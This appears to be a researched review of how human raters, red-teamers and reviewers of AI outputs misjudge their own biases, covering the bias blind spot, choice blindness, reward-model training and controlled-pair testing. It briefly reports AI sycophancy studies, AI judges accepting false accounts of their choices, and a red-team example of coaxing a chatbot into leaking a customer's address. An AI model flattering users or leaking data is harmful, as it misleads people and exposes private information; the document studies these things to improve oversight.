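# Human evaluators' blindness to their own biases when judging AI outputs

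## The bias blind spot and the people who judge AI outputs

The bias blind spot is the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people. Psychologists have found it in students, doctors and forensic experts, mostly by asking them how strongly a given bias affects them and how strongly it affects others. It matters for AI because developers use human judgements to train and check their systems. People decide which of two answers is better, whether a model has misbehaved, and whether a piece of work is good enough to use.

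### Raters, red-teamers and reviewers

An evaluator is anyone who judges AI outputs or behaviour. The word covers three jobs, and the example tasks here are invented.

A rater scores or compares AI answers, often to produce training data. She might see two answers to the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" and click the one she thinks is better. The developer collects many thousands of these clicks and trains a model on them.

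A red-teamer looks for a model's faults by trying to make it misbehave. He might try to talk a customer-service chatbot into giving out another customer's address, then record which attempts worked. The developer uses the record to fix the model or to decide whether to release it.

A reviewer reads a model's finished work or transcripts and decides whether they are acceptable. She might read a forty-page safety analysis that an AI agent wrote, and either approve it or send it back. If she approves it, other people act on the analysis because she did.

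In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper on the UK AI Security Institute's website, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgements enter every stage of alignment training (the work of making AI systems behave as people want), from curating data to overseeing systems while they run. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision. One is biased and context-sensitive judgement, and others include limited attention and limited expertise. They call the cognitive and social properties of these judgements "strikingly under-examined".

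Reviewers' mistakes may be the hardest to undo. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes research tasks in which people make systematic errors when judging whether an output is correct. Whole scientific fields have rejected well-supported ideas for years until later work exposed the error. In alignment research, the correction may come too late, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake.

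### How comparisons become a reward model

Raters cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so developers use human comparisons of answers to train a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer. They then use these predictions to train the original model.

The reward model reads a question and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The usual way to connect these numbers to the raters' clicks is the Bradley–Terry formula from statistics:

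P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If A and B have the same reward, it gives a 50% chance that a rater picks A. The chance is 73% if A is one point ahead and 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances fit the raters' choices. The developer then uses the reward model in place of the raters, training the chatbot further to give answers that get high rewards.

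The formula has no term for why someone preferred an answer. In an invented example, two answers are equally accurate, but raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. The formula fits those choices by making the longer answer's reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot then gains 0.41 points by padding its answer. Hiring ten times as many raters with the same taste would only make the 0.41 estimate more precise.

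Averaging many ratings reduces noise, which is error that scatters in all directions, but it doesn't remove bias, which is error that leans in one direction. A tired rater who misclicks adds noise. A panel has a shared bias if most of its members like long answers, and those members will agree with each other.

### Why bias is easier to see in other people

A rater with a taste for long answers could in principle notice it and compensate. Two habits of mind get in the way.

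The introspection illusion is people's trust that they can tell whether they were biased by examining their own thoughts, even though most bias leaves no trace there. A rater who asks herself whether an answer's length swayed her finds only thoughts about how thorough it was, and concludes that length didn't matter. Such self-reports can be unreliable, and in some experiments people have explained choices they never made. The rater can't examine a colleague's thoughts, so she sees only that he keeps choosing the longer answers.

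Naive realism is the assumption that one sees things as they are, so people who disagree must be biased. If a colleague chooses a different answer, a rater's first explanation is that something has distorted the colleague's view.

Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, give vanity as a third possible source of the blind spot, since people like to think of themselves as rational and bias sounds like a defect.

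### The original studies

Pronin, Lin and Ross first demonstrated this blind spot in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, including taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and marking down a proposal because the other side in a negotiation made it. The descriptions used the words "effect" and "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly), the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. They rated themselves as less susceptible to all eight biases.

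Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so the next survey asked thirty students to compare themselves with their average classmate. The gap shrank, with students rating themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, and it was reliable for only four of the eight biases when each was tested separately. This survey also included three faults that people usually notice in themselves, at the time or afterwards: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (expecting to finish sooner than one does). The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, 5.68 against 5.05, but the difference could be due to chance. Pronin and colleagues concluded that people will admit to faults they can notice in themselves.

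Pronin and colleagues then took a longer list of biases to San Francisco International Airport, where 76 travellers compared themselves with the average traveller there that day. Six psychology students had separately judged how aware people become of each bias in themselves and how badly it reflects on them. The travellers rated themselves 0.53 points less biased than average on the biases that are hard to notice, but almost the same as average (a difference of 0.04) on the easy ones. They also rated themselves 0.61 points less biased on the embarrassing biases and no less biased on the harmless ones. The hard-to-notice biases and the embarrassing ones were mostly the same, so the survey cannot separate failing to see a bias from not wanting to admit it. The researchers concede this and argue that the two reinforce each other.

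A general question about susceptibility is rather abstract. Two further experiments tested whether people would recognise a bias they had shown minutes earlier.

In one study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. These 79 then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 (24%) thought they had rated themselves too highly, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

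The other experiment used twenty pairs of students and a sham test of "social intelligence". The experimenter told one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had scored 14 out of 18, and told the other 6 out of 18. Both then rated how valid the test was. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the "successful" student rated the test as more valid than their partner did. In those pairs, the successful students gave it an average of 4.53 on a 7-point scale, and their partners gave it 2.13. The students then read a description of this self-protective tendency, looked at both scores and both validity ratings, and rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's validity rating. They rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

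This study is the closest to a rating job, since two people judge the same thing, disagree, and each have to say what went wrong. It is also the weakest statistically. When the question named a "self-protective" tendency instead of asking about influence, the scores were only 4.07 and 3.67, a difference that could be chance. Most of the effect came from the winners, who saw much more bias in the losers' complaints (5.00) than in their own satisfaction (3.67). The losers saw about as much bias in themselves as in the winners. Because the partners always had opposite scores, we can't tell from this experiment whether people see more bias in others in general or only in others who disagree with them.

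### What a group average can and cannot show

None of these results identifies any particular person as biased. A student who says she is less biased than her classmates may well be right. But if the members of a group rate themselves, on average, as less biased than the group's average member, some of them have misjudged how they compare with the others.

The personality ratings allow a rough count of how many students misjudged themselves. Pronin and colleagues note that at most 46 of the 91 students could belong to the better half, yet 79 claimed to. If "average" means the midpoint of the group, at least 33 of them were wrong. After reading about the effect, 60 of the 79 stood by their ratings or raised them. At most 46 of those 60 could be correct, so at least 14 students were defending a false claim, though the data don't identify which ones.

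A company that hires raters can be fairly sure that some of the people who call themselves objective are not, but it cannot use their claims to tell which ones.

### Replications

The original samples were small, between 24 and 91 people. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the classmate survey and the personality ratings in Hong Kong and the United States, with 969 participants, and registered their plans in advance. The main effect was 1.00 standard deviations, slightly larger than the original 0.86.

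The replications corrected one finding. With more participants, a gap of 0.34 also appeared for procrastination, public speaking and the planning fallacy. People claim to do better than others on these too, though by a smaller margin, and the original study was probably too small to detect it. This is presumably why FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed", which seems harsh on the main result. The finding that people deny their own bias also held up. Only 109 of 621 Americans (18%) accepted that they had flattered themselves, as did only 9 of 43 students in Hong Kong, although the students already knew the research on biases in judgement. Nobody in this project repeated the sham test.

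In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with 1,057 participants and found the gap again for every bias they tested.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Scale | Self | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pronin and colleagues | 24 students | Average American | 1–9 | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| Pronin and colleagues | 30 students | Average classmate | 1–9 | 5.05 | 5.85 |
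| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 45 students, Hong Kong | Average student | 1–9 | 5.60 | 6.35 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 303 online, US | Other people | 1–9 | 4.64 | 5.78 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 621 online, US | Average American | 1–9 | 4.69 | 6.48 |
| Mandel and colleagues | 653 online, US and Canada | Average respondent | 1–7 | 4.20 | 4.73 |
| Mandel and colleagues | 404 online, US and Canada | Average respondent | 1–7 | 4.36 | 4.84 |

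### The dispute over causes

Mandel and colleagues do not doubt the gap. They doubt that it shows a failure of self-knowledge, and they tested three explanations for it.

One possibility is that people who claim to be less biased really are, but researchers found little support for this. The link between the blind spot and ability matters more for choosing evaluators.

Another proposed explanation for the bias blind spot is the introspection illusion. Earlier work had found that people look inward to judge themselves and at behaviour to judge others. Researchers asked participants how much they had tried to "get inside" a person's head when judging that person's bias, and how much they had considered how people generally behave. Participants said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. Differences in reliance on introspection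 explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. This is weak support for the theory, but the measure depends on people accurately reporting how they reached a judgement, which, according to the theory, they do badly.

Mandel and colleagues favour a conversational explanation. Participants typically read in a questionnaire that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, and are then asked how far the average person shows it. A cooperative participant repeats what she has just read, but nothing in it commits her to the same view of herself. In line with this, 74% of participants in the first experiment rated others above the middle of the scale while only 50% rated themselves there, and self-ratings varied more from person to person. If this explanation is right, they write, the blind spot may have little importance outside the laboratory, and training people out of it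 would be wasted effort.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Mandel and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, and they never tested it directly by varying the wording of the questionnaire. Any gap of this kind would tend to produce more ratings above the midpoint for others, whatever its cause. Self-ratings would vary more anyway, because participants differ from one another but all rate the same "average respondent."

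Some evidence also suggests that the gap does not depend entirely on hinting that people are biased. Pronin and colleagues weakened that hint after their first survey by changing "people" to "some people" in the descriptions, and the gap remained. It was smaller, but the comparison group had changed too. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, avoided asking about bias. They gave 1,014 people short scenarios, such as a professor assessing a job candidate whom the professor likes and whose publication record is average. Half predicted their own reaction and half predicted a named stranger's. On a scale from −4 to +4, those predicting a stranger's reaction expected prior opinions to sway it by 0.26 points, compared with 0.02 among those predicting their own. These numbers are small, but the participants had not been told in any scenario that people are biased.

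Wang and Jeon also found that the gap closed when participants predicted their own reaction and another person's side by side, expecting about the same pull on each (1.11 and 1.14). Comparison with a group that judged only other people showed that participants had become more generous to the other person but no more suspicious of themselves. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* reports a similar result for predictability, where the gap weakened or vanished once the same person judged both self and others. Side-by-side judgement does not always have this effect, since most of the participants in the table above rated both and the gap remained. But a training exercise that made raters think better of their colleagues could improve their scores on a blind-spot questionnaire while leaving their ratings as biased as before.

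The gap is real and easy to reproduce, but its cause is unsettled, and some of it may come from how the questionnaires are worded. For AI evaluation, the cause matters less than whether people who have shown a bias can tell that they have. At least 14 of those 79 students could not, whatever the reason for their answers.

### People judging algorithms

In the studies described so far, participants judged themselves and other people. A few experiments come closer to AI evaluation, though none involved professional raters.

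In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), researchers trained algorithms on participants' own decisions. Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the decisions were the same, and as much bias in the algorithm as in other people. The effect remained when participants were offered a cash bonus for bias judgements that matched those of another participant who saw the same decisions, according to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. Participants with the largest blind spots also showed the largest difference between the bias they saw in the algorithm and the bias they saw in themselves.

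Naive realism also affects how people judge chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes it less accurate. According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, participants stated their views on subjects such as gun control, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their beliefs, or one told to challenge them. They viewed the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased. The participants were not producing training data, but if raters behave the same way, a developer who asks them to flag politically biased answers will partly collect answers the raters disagree with.

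People also misjudge how much an algorithm has influenced them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but both had shifted their responses by the same amount.

In the experiment with algorithms trained on people's own decisions, participants were more likely to correct for bias when they believed the decisions came from an algorithm than when they believed the decisions were their own. This is the experiment's most useful result for designing an evaluation. People will correct a bias they can see, but an evaluator who feels unbiased has no reason to correct anything, and she can feel that way even if she is biased. The evaluation procedure therefore has to correct for her bias even if she never notices it.

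## Whether evaluators can report what swayed their judgement

A developer who suspects that raters are biased could ask them to give their reasons for each comparison in a text box, rate their confidence on a slider, and confirm that they judged fairly. This is inexpensive, and people answer such questions readily, but whether the answers can be trusted depends on how people arrive at them.

Most of the evidence comes from shoppers, students and volunteers judging photographs. One experiment used AI answers and gives some reason to doubt raters' written explanations, though less than a reader would infer from its headline number.

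### How people look for their own bias

Because of the introspection illusion, a rater can sincerely deny a bias that her own record shows. Suppose a rater tends to prefer whichever answer she reads second. When her supervisor asks whether the order swayed her, she doesn't remember thinking about it, so she says no. The supervisor then checks her record and finds that she chose the second answer in 140 of 200 comparisons. His conclusion differs from hers because he relies on her record, which is better evidence than her memory of what she was thinking.

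Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, reviews the research on this illusion. Pronin and Kugler tested it in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). Participants gave more weight to thoughts than to behaviour when assessing their own bias, but not when assessing someone else's.

People judge their own bias by their own thoughts partly because they lack access to anyone else's, but they also overrate what they find when they look inward. Pronin reports that the blind spot remained even when participants had detailed access to another person's thoughts. Participants also said that inner evidence tells them more about their own bias than about other people's. It is less certain how much of the blind spot this overrating explains, because Mandel and colleagues found only a very weak link between the two.

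If people do overrate introspection, asking a rater to reflect harder won't help much, because she will only examine the same thoughts more carefully. Her assurance that she was fair is also weak evidence. Pronin's review describes people who claimed to be free of racial or gender bias right after showing it, and in some cases those who claimed the most objectivity showed the most bias. Similarly, doctors accept that gifts from drug companies sway other doctors but think they aren't swayed themselves.

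### Stockings and plausible reasons

The classic evidence on the reasons people give for their choices comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They presented their study as a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

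The researchers found the effect of position by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes. They could not say why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers may be used to looking at everything before they commit. Raters who compare AI answers side by side are in a similar situation, except that the answers usually do differ in quality, so raters can mention a real difference when they explain their choice.

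Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people infer a plausible cause for their choice and report that, rather than observing the actual cause. Another of their experiments supports this better than the stocking experiment does. They gave 152 students a harrowing scene from a novel, leaving out a description of a baby's messy crib for some of them. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. The students who had not read it were then shown it, and predicted almost exactly the same effect. If people who never had the experience give the same explanation as people who did, the explanation probably doesn't come from introspection.

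People can also get cause and effect backwards. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who acted warm in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their overall liking had affected these ratings, and those who saw the cold version claimed that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. Many evaluations ask for separate scores on qualities such as accuracy, clarity and tone. If the same thing happens there, a rater who dislikes an answer's tone could mark down its accuracy and then sincerely cite the inaccuracy as her reason for disliking the answer.

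We can't tell from these experiments how often people are wrong about what influenced them, because Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own guesses about what would influence the participants were no better than the participants' reports. They expect reports to be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A rater who rejects an answer because it gives the wrong dose of a drug will therefore probably report the reason correctly, while one who prefers an answer because it appears on the right-hand side probably won't. Length falls in between, since raters can easily notice it but can also easily redescribe it as thoroughness.

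Two recent papers give evidence against the pessimistic reading. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies of choices between options that differ in several ways, such as homes to rent. Participants described how they had chosen, and the researchers compared each description with a statistical model of that person's actual choices. They conclude that people often do know how they made such choices, and that participants' reports were more accurate than those of informed observers. So a rater may well be able to say that she puts accuracy ahead of friendliness. But the result also fits Nisbett and Wilson's condition, because the attributes of a flat are noticeable, plausible causes, which people should report well. It gives little reason to expect that she could report an effect of an answer's position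 on the screen.

The other objection is philosophical. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, the shoppers may have introspected accurately on their decision process, and the experiment tested whether they knew what had caused it. That may vindicate introspection as a source of knowledge, but a developer still needs to know the cause. If an answer's position determines which one a rater chooses, the reward model will learn from that choice even if she describes her deliberations accurately.

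### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stockings experiment shows that people as a group gave wrong reasons, but it can't show which individuals did, since a few shoppers might have picked the right-most pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individual cases. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

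Participants spotted only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting what they said in later interviews raised this to 26% at most. The researchers called the effect choice blindness, which means failing to notice that the choice you are asked to explain is not the one you made.

The participants' explanations are more relevant to evaluators than the detection rate. Independent judges rated the explanations for confidence, detail and emotion, and found no difference between those given for real choices and those given for swapped ones. Some participants praised features that only the swapped-in face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance saying they liked her smile while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling. So a confident, detailed reason can be false, and readers can't detect this from its style.

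Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted this experiment to the rating of AI answers. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Participants read the context, saw the two answers side by side and clicked on the one they thought was better. In half the trials, after a pause of less than a second, they were shown a single answer, told that they had chosen it, and asked why. In four trials per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

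Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). For the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", one participant chose an answer explaining that people had associated Venus, bright in the morning sky, with the Devil. The next page displayed the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant defended it as "specific and accurate information", citing its claim about the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. A developer who read only this explanation would think the participant had checked the facts and found them correct.

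### What the 91% measures

The figure is not a rate of wrong labels, because participants had already clicked before Wu swapped anything, and an ordinary rating platform would have recorded their actual choice. Real platforms do not swap answers, and Wu notes that professional ones often keep both answers on screen. Wu's label-corruption experiment doesn't give the rate of wrong labels either, since it measures the damage they would do.

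Many participants may also have had only weak preferences. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. It seems more likely that many pairs were close calls than that participants had firm preferences that differed from the original raters'. Someone who barely preferred one answer could accept the other without much self-deception.

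The written reasons are a better test of self-knowledge, and they are more mixed than the headline. Wu sorted them by which answer they described:

| Content of the written reason | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Describes the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

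Only the 42 reasons that describe the swapped-in answer, about one in five, are clearly invented. More participants described the answer they had actually chosen, even with the other one in front of them, which Wu takes as a sign of implicit memory. The largest group wrote things like "Good response. I like it", which would be useless to a developer even if the answers had not been swapped.

Language models did most of this sorting. Two decided whether each reason contained an objection and agreed every time, which is plausible for such a simple task. Deciding which answer a reason describes is harder. Four models first classified the reasons, with a manual check, and three more then moved 13 reasons out of one category into others. Wu acknowledges that human coders should check at least a sample. Sorting errors could shift the 21% somewhat but are unlikely to affect the 9%.

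The sample is a bigger limitation. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected, so all 18 objections came from 11 people. Wu gives a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way, but the true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the 200 swaps as independent, even though each person saw four of them. Professional raters and people who write no explanations might also behave differently.

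Forty percent of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either by objecting during the task or by describing them in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine of them described the swaps only in the questionnaire. They may not have realised until it prompted them, or they may have known all along and kept quiet.

### Noticing without speaking up

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and asked which was more beautiful, then displayed the picture the person had not chosen on 8 of 30 trials. An eye-tracker measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white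 faces, which are closer to the pictures in the original study.

Participants pointed out 56% of the photograph swaps as they happened. Afterwards, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned. They wrongly picked only about 3% of the unswapped pairs, so they were not guessing. Their pupils had also widened at the swaps they didn't mention. Only 10 of the 41 participants pointed out the very first swap when it happened, but 31 later identified it.

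Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight admitted making up reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. Many participants who had spoken up only some of the time had first blamed themselves for pressing the wrong key, or blamed the computer.

This is a serious challenge to the usual interpretation of choice blindness. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the original study ruled out the possibility that participants were simply afraid to say something odd was going on. But interviews are self-reports, so they are weak evidence in a dispute over whether self-reports can be trusted. The same goes for the reasons Grassi's participants gave for staying silent. The memory test and the pupil measurements are harder to dismiss.

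The challenge is weaker for faces. Participants later picked out only 29% of the face swaps they had let pass. But they also picked out only about half of the swaps they had pointed out aloud, so the memory test must miss some swaps that people noticed. Their pupils widened even at face swaps they neither mentioned nor remembered. That could mean they noticed and forgot, or that the brain registered a mismatch without their becoming aware of it. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence for hidden detection "conclusive", which seems right for the photographs but too strong for the faces.

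| Experiment | Swapped item | People | Swaps | Pointed out at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces, by card trick | 120 | 354 | 13% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs, on screen | 41 | 328 | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces, on screen | 23 | 184 | 60% |
| Wu | AI answers, on screen | 50 | 200 | 9% |

Some of the gap between the last row and the two above it comes from scoring. Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation as a detection if it clearly referred to the picture originally chosen, whereas Wu counted only explicit objections. Including the 69 reasons that describe the original answer would raise Wu's detection rate to 43.5%. This is an upper bound, because some of those participants may have been writing from memory without looking closely at the page, but the 91% still depends considerably on how detection is defined.

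Wu knows of the pupil study and replies that the distinction makes no difference in practice, because someone who notices an error and says nothing produces the same bad data as someone who misses it. That is true of data already collected, but the distinction matters a good deal for fixing the procedure. If raters notice problems but assume that the website must be right, a button marked "this is not what I chose" and an instruction to use it could get many of those problems reported, but the button wouldn't help if raters don't notice them. Online workers might also keep quiet to protect their ratings, since Wu accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work.

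Choice blindness is a problem for anyone relying on written reasons, even if participants knew they were looking at the wrong picture and were only being polite. When asked, they still gave reasons for choices they had not made.

### Misjudging the influence of an algorithm

Evaluators increasingly work with AI tools, so a developer might also ask them how much a tool swayed their judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* suggests that their answers would be misleading. Participants in its experiment said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

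In one experiment, 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. After 30 rounds alone, each person did 30 rounds with each of three algorithms. One always gave the right answer, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one was noisy, with errors in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so any change in their estimates came from what they had learned in earlier rounds and not from copying. At the end they rated how much each algorithm had influenced their responses, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

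Participants rated the accurate algorithm about a point more influential than the biased one. Yet the biased algorithm had shifted their estimates about two points to the right compared with the rounds they did alone, and the accurate one had reduced their average error by about one and a half points.

The biased algorithm shifted judgements in one direction, while the accurate one reduced error, so calling their influences equal takes some interpretation. One of the researchers' comparisons divides each change by the participant's starting level. Participants began with almost no bias on average, so this means dividing by numbers close to zero, which makes the result very imprecise. The other comparison measures how much more bias the biased algorithm produced than the other two algorithms, and how much more the accurate algorithm improved accuracy than the other two did. By that measure,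 the two influences were almost exactly equal. This is decent evidence that people underrated the biased algorithm's influence, but it doesn't establish that the two effects were the same size.

Some participants may also have reasonably taken the question to be about how much they had chosen to rely on the algorithm, since in every round they had to decide how much weight to give its answer in a joint estimate. Such reports would also fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory well, because an algorithm that is usually right is a plausible influence, while few people expect to learn a bias from one that is usually wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who says that she ignored a tool's bad suggestions may have meant to ignore them but been influenced by them anyway.

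### What to ask evaluators for

Evaluators' comments are still useful, especially about things the evaluators can observe, such as the instructions. If several evaluators write that they didn't know whether to penalise an answer for refusing a harmless request, the instructions need rewriting. The developer can rewrite them without knowing what caused any particular rating.

Confidence ratings can help identify close calls. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people who had been surer of a choice were more likely to object when the computer displayed the wrong picture. Participants gave these ratings right after choosing, before explaining anything. The timing probably matters, because Johansson's participants defended swapped choices as confidently as real ones. A developer could send low-confidence comparisons to more raters or give those comparisons less weight. But high confidence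 isn't evidence of fairness, since a rater may feel very sure about an answer she prefers for its length.

Raters' stated reasons are useful when they make a claim about the answer that someone else can check. If a rater writes "Answer B gives the wrong dose", a pharmacist can look up the dose, so the comment is useful even if the rater really chose A for its friendly tone. "I chose A because it was more accurate" is a claim about the rater's mind, and others can check only whether A was more accurate, not whether that was why the rater chose it. Forms that ask for specific errors, with the passage that contains each one, would therefore produce more useful responses than a box labelled "reason for your choice". They would also reduce the vague praise that made up over a third of the responses in Wu's experiment.

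Pronin's review notes that analysing why they prefer something can lead people away from what they really prefer. If raters have to justify every comparison, they may start to favour answers that are easy to justify. Collecting the choice first and asking for reasons on only a sample of comparisons would limit this, although nobody seems to have tested it with people rating AI outputs. Using AI judges instead doesn't avoid the problem of unreliable explanations, since Wu found that some of them also accept a false account of their own choice.

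An evaluator cannot certify that something had no effect on her judgement. She may sincerely say that she ignored an answer's length, its position on the screen or a tool's suggestion, even though any of these could have had a large effect on her. To find out whether length swayed her, the developer has to vary the length and see whether her choices change.

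## Testing which features of an answer sway evaluators

The simplest way to vary one feature at a time is to use a controlled pair, two answers that differ only in that feature. If the feature has no effect, evaluators should choose each version about half the time. A clear departure from half shows how much the feature sways them as a group, even if none of them noticed it.

### How to run the test

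1. Choose a feature that should not affect the verdict, and write down why before collecting any data. Tone, for example, shouldn't matter if the question is which answer is more accurate.
2. Write an answer to each question, then make a second version that changes only that feature. A language model can do the rewriting, but someone who knows the subject has to confirm that both versions make the same claims.
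3. Ask a separate group of people whether they can see the intended difference, and whether they see any others.
4. Randomise which version appears first, and mix the pairs in with ordinary comparisons so that evaluators don't guess the purpose.
5. Collect all the choices before asking any questions about them.
6. Ask evaluators how much the feature swayed their own choices, and how much it swayed other evaluators.

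Rewriting is the hardest part because features tend to change together. When Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to sound unsure, the models also refused to answer in 24% of cases instead of 3.5%. When the researchers asked for simpler language, readers also tended to find the answers less assertive. The developer should rewrite or drop any pair with a side effect like this.

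### An invented example

Suppose 40 evaluators each judge ten pairs of answers to medical questions. The two answers in each pair are equally accurate, but one is more assertive. Evaluators choose the more assertive answer in 260 of the 400 comparisons, or 65%. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 70%.

That interval is slightly too narrow because it treats the 400 choices as independent, even though each evaluator made ten of them. If any two choices by the same evaluator have a correlation of 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, and the interval widens to about 59% to 71%, so tone still clearly mattered.

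In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, which is the scale the Bradley–Terry formula uses for rewards), the effect is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. This can be compared with the effect of real differences in quality. Suppose evaluators would choose a better answer over a worse one 60% of the time if both had the same tone, which is a lead of 0.41. If the worse answer is the assertive one and the two effects add, the lead becomes −0.21, and evaluators choose the better answer only 45% of the time.

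The developer then asks the evaluators to explain their choices, and two of the 40 (5%) mention tone. This suggests that most of them didn't know what had swayed them, though some may have known that tone mattered and not thought it worth writing down. A direct question is better, especially if it uses the same units as the measurement: "Out of 100 pairs like these, how often would you choose the more confident-sounding answer?"

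Say the average reply is 52 for oneself and 61 for other evaluators. The nine-point gap is the bias blind spot as psychologists usually measure it. The 13-point gap between 52 and the measured 65 shows that the evaluators are wrong about themselves, which a questionnaire alone can't show. If they had said 52 for both themselves and others, they would have been just as wrong about themselves, but they would have had no blind spot because they wouldn't have known that tone affects people at all.

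The question shouldn't mention that people are known to favour confident answers, because Mandel and colleagues suspect that participants just repeat such hints when they judge others. It is also safer to ask a random half of the evaluators about themselves and the other half about their colleagues, since Wang and Jeon found that the gap can close when one person judges both.

The test measures a group much more precisely than an individual. If each evaluator makes ten choices, one evaluator's percentage has a standard error of about 15 points. Reducing that to five points would take about 90 pairs per person.

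### Whether anyone has run the full test

No published study appears to have measured how much a feature of an AI answer sways evaluators and then asked the same evaluators how much it swayed them and others. In *Blind Spots and Biases*, a review of cognitive biases in people who label data, Gautam and Srinath (2024) note that research on crowd work has often focused on accuracy and paid limited attention to bias.

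The most closely related work compares what people say they want with what they choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates people's stated priorities to the features they reward in AI answers, and calls the relationship an open question. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports that an AI predicted people's choices about risk better from their earlier choices than from their descriptions of their preferences, and that as few as two earlier choices could be as informative as the description. Both papers fit the view that developers should trust choices over statements, but a person's priorities are different from her beliefs about what biased her.

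Research on individual features therefore mostly measures only whether they sway evaluators. Sycophancy is the main exception, because several researchers have also studied whether people notice it.

### Assertiveness and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues studied tone in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They told several language models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

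Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. For factual errors and inconsistencies (places where the answer misrepresents information in the request), crowdworkers reported error rates 5 to 8 percentage points below the researchers' in the cautious answers and 17 to 22 points below in the assertive ones.

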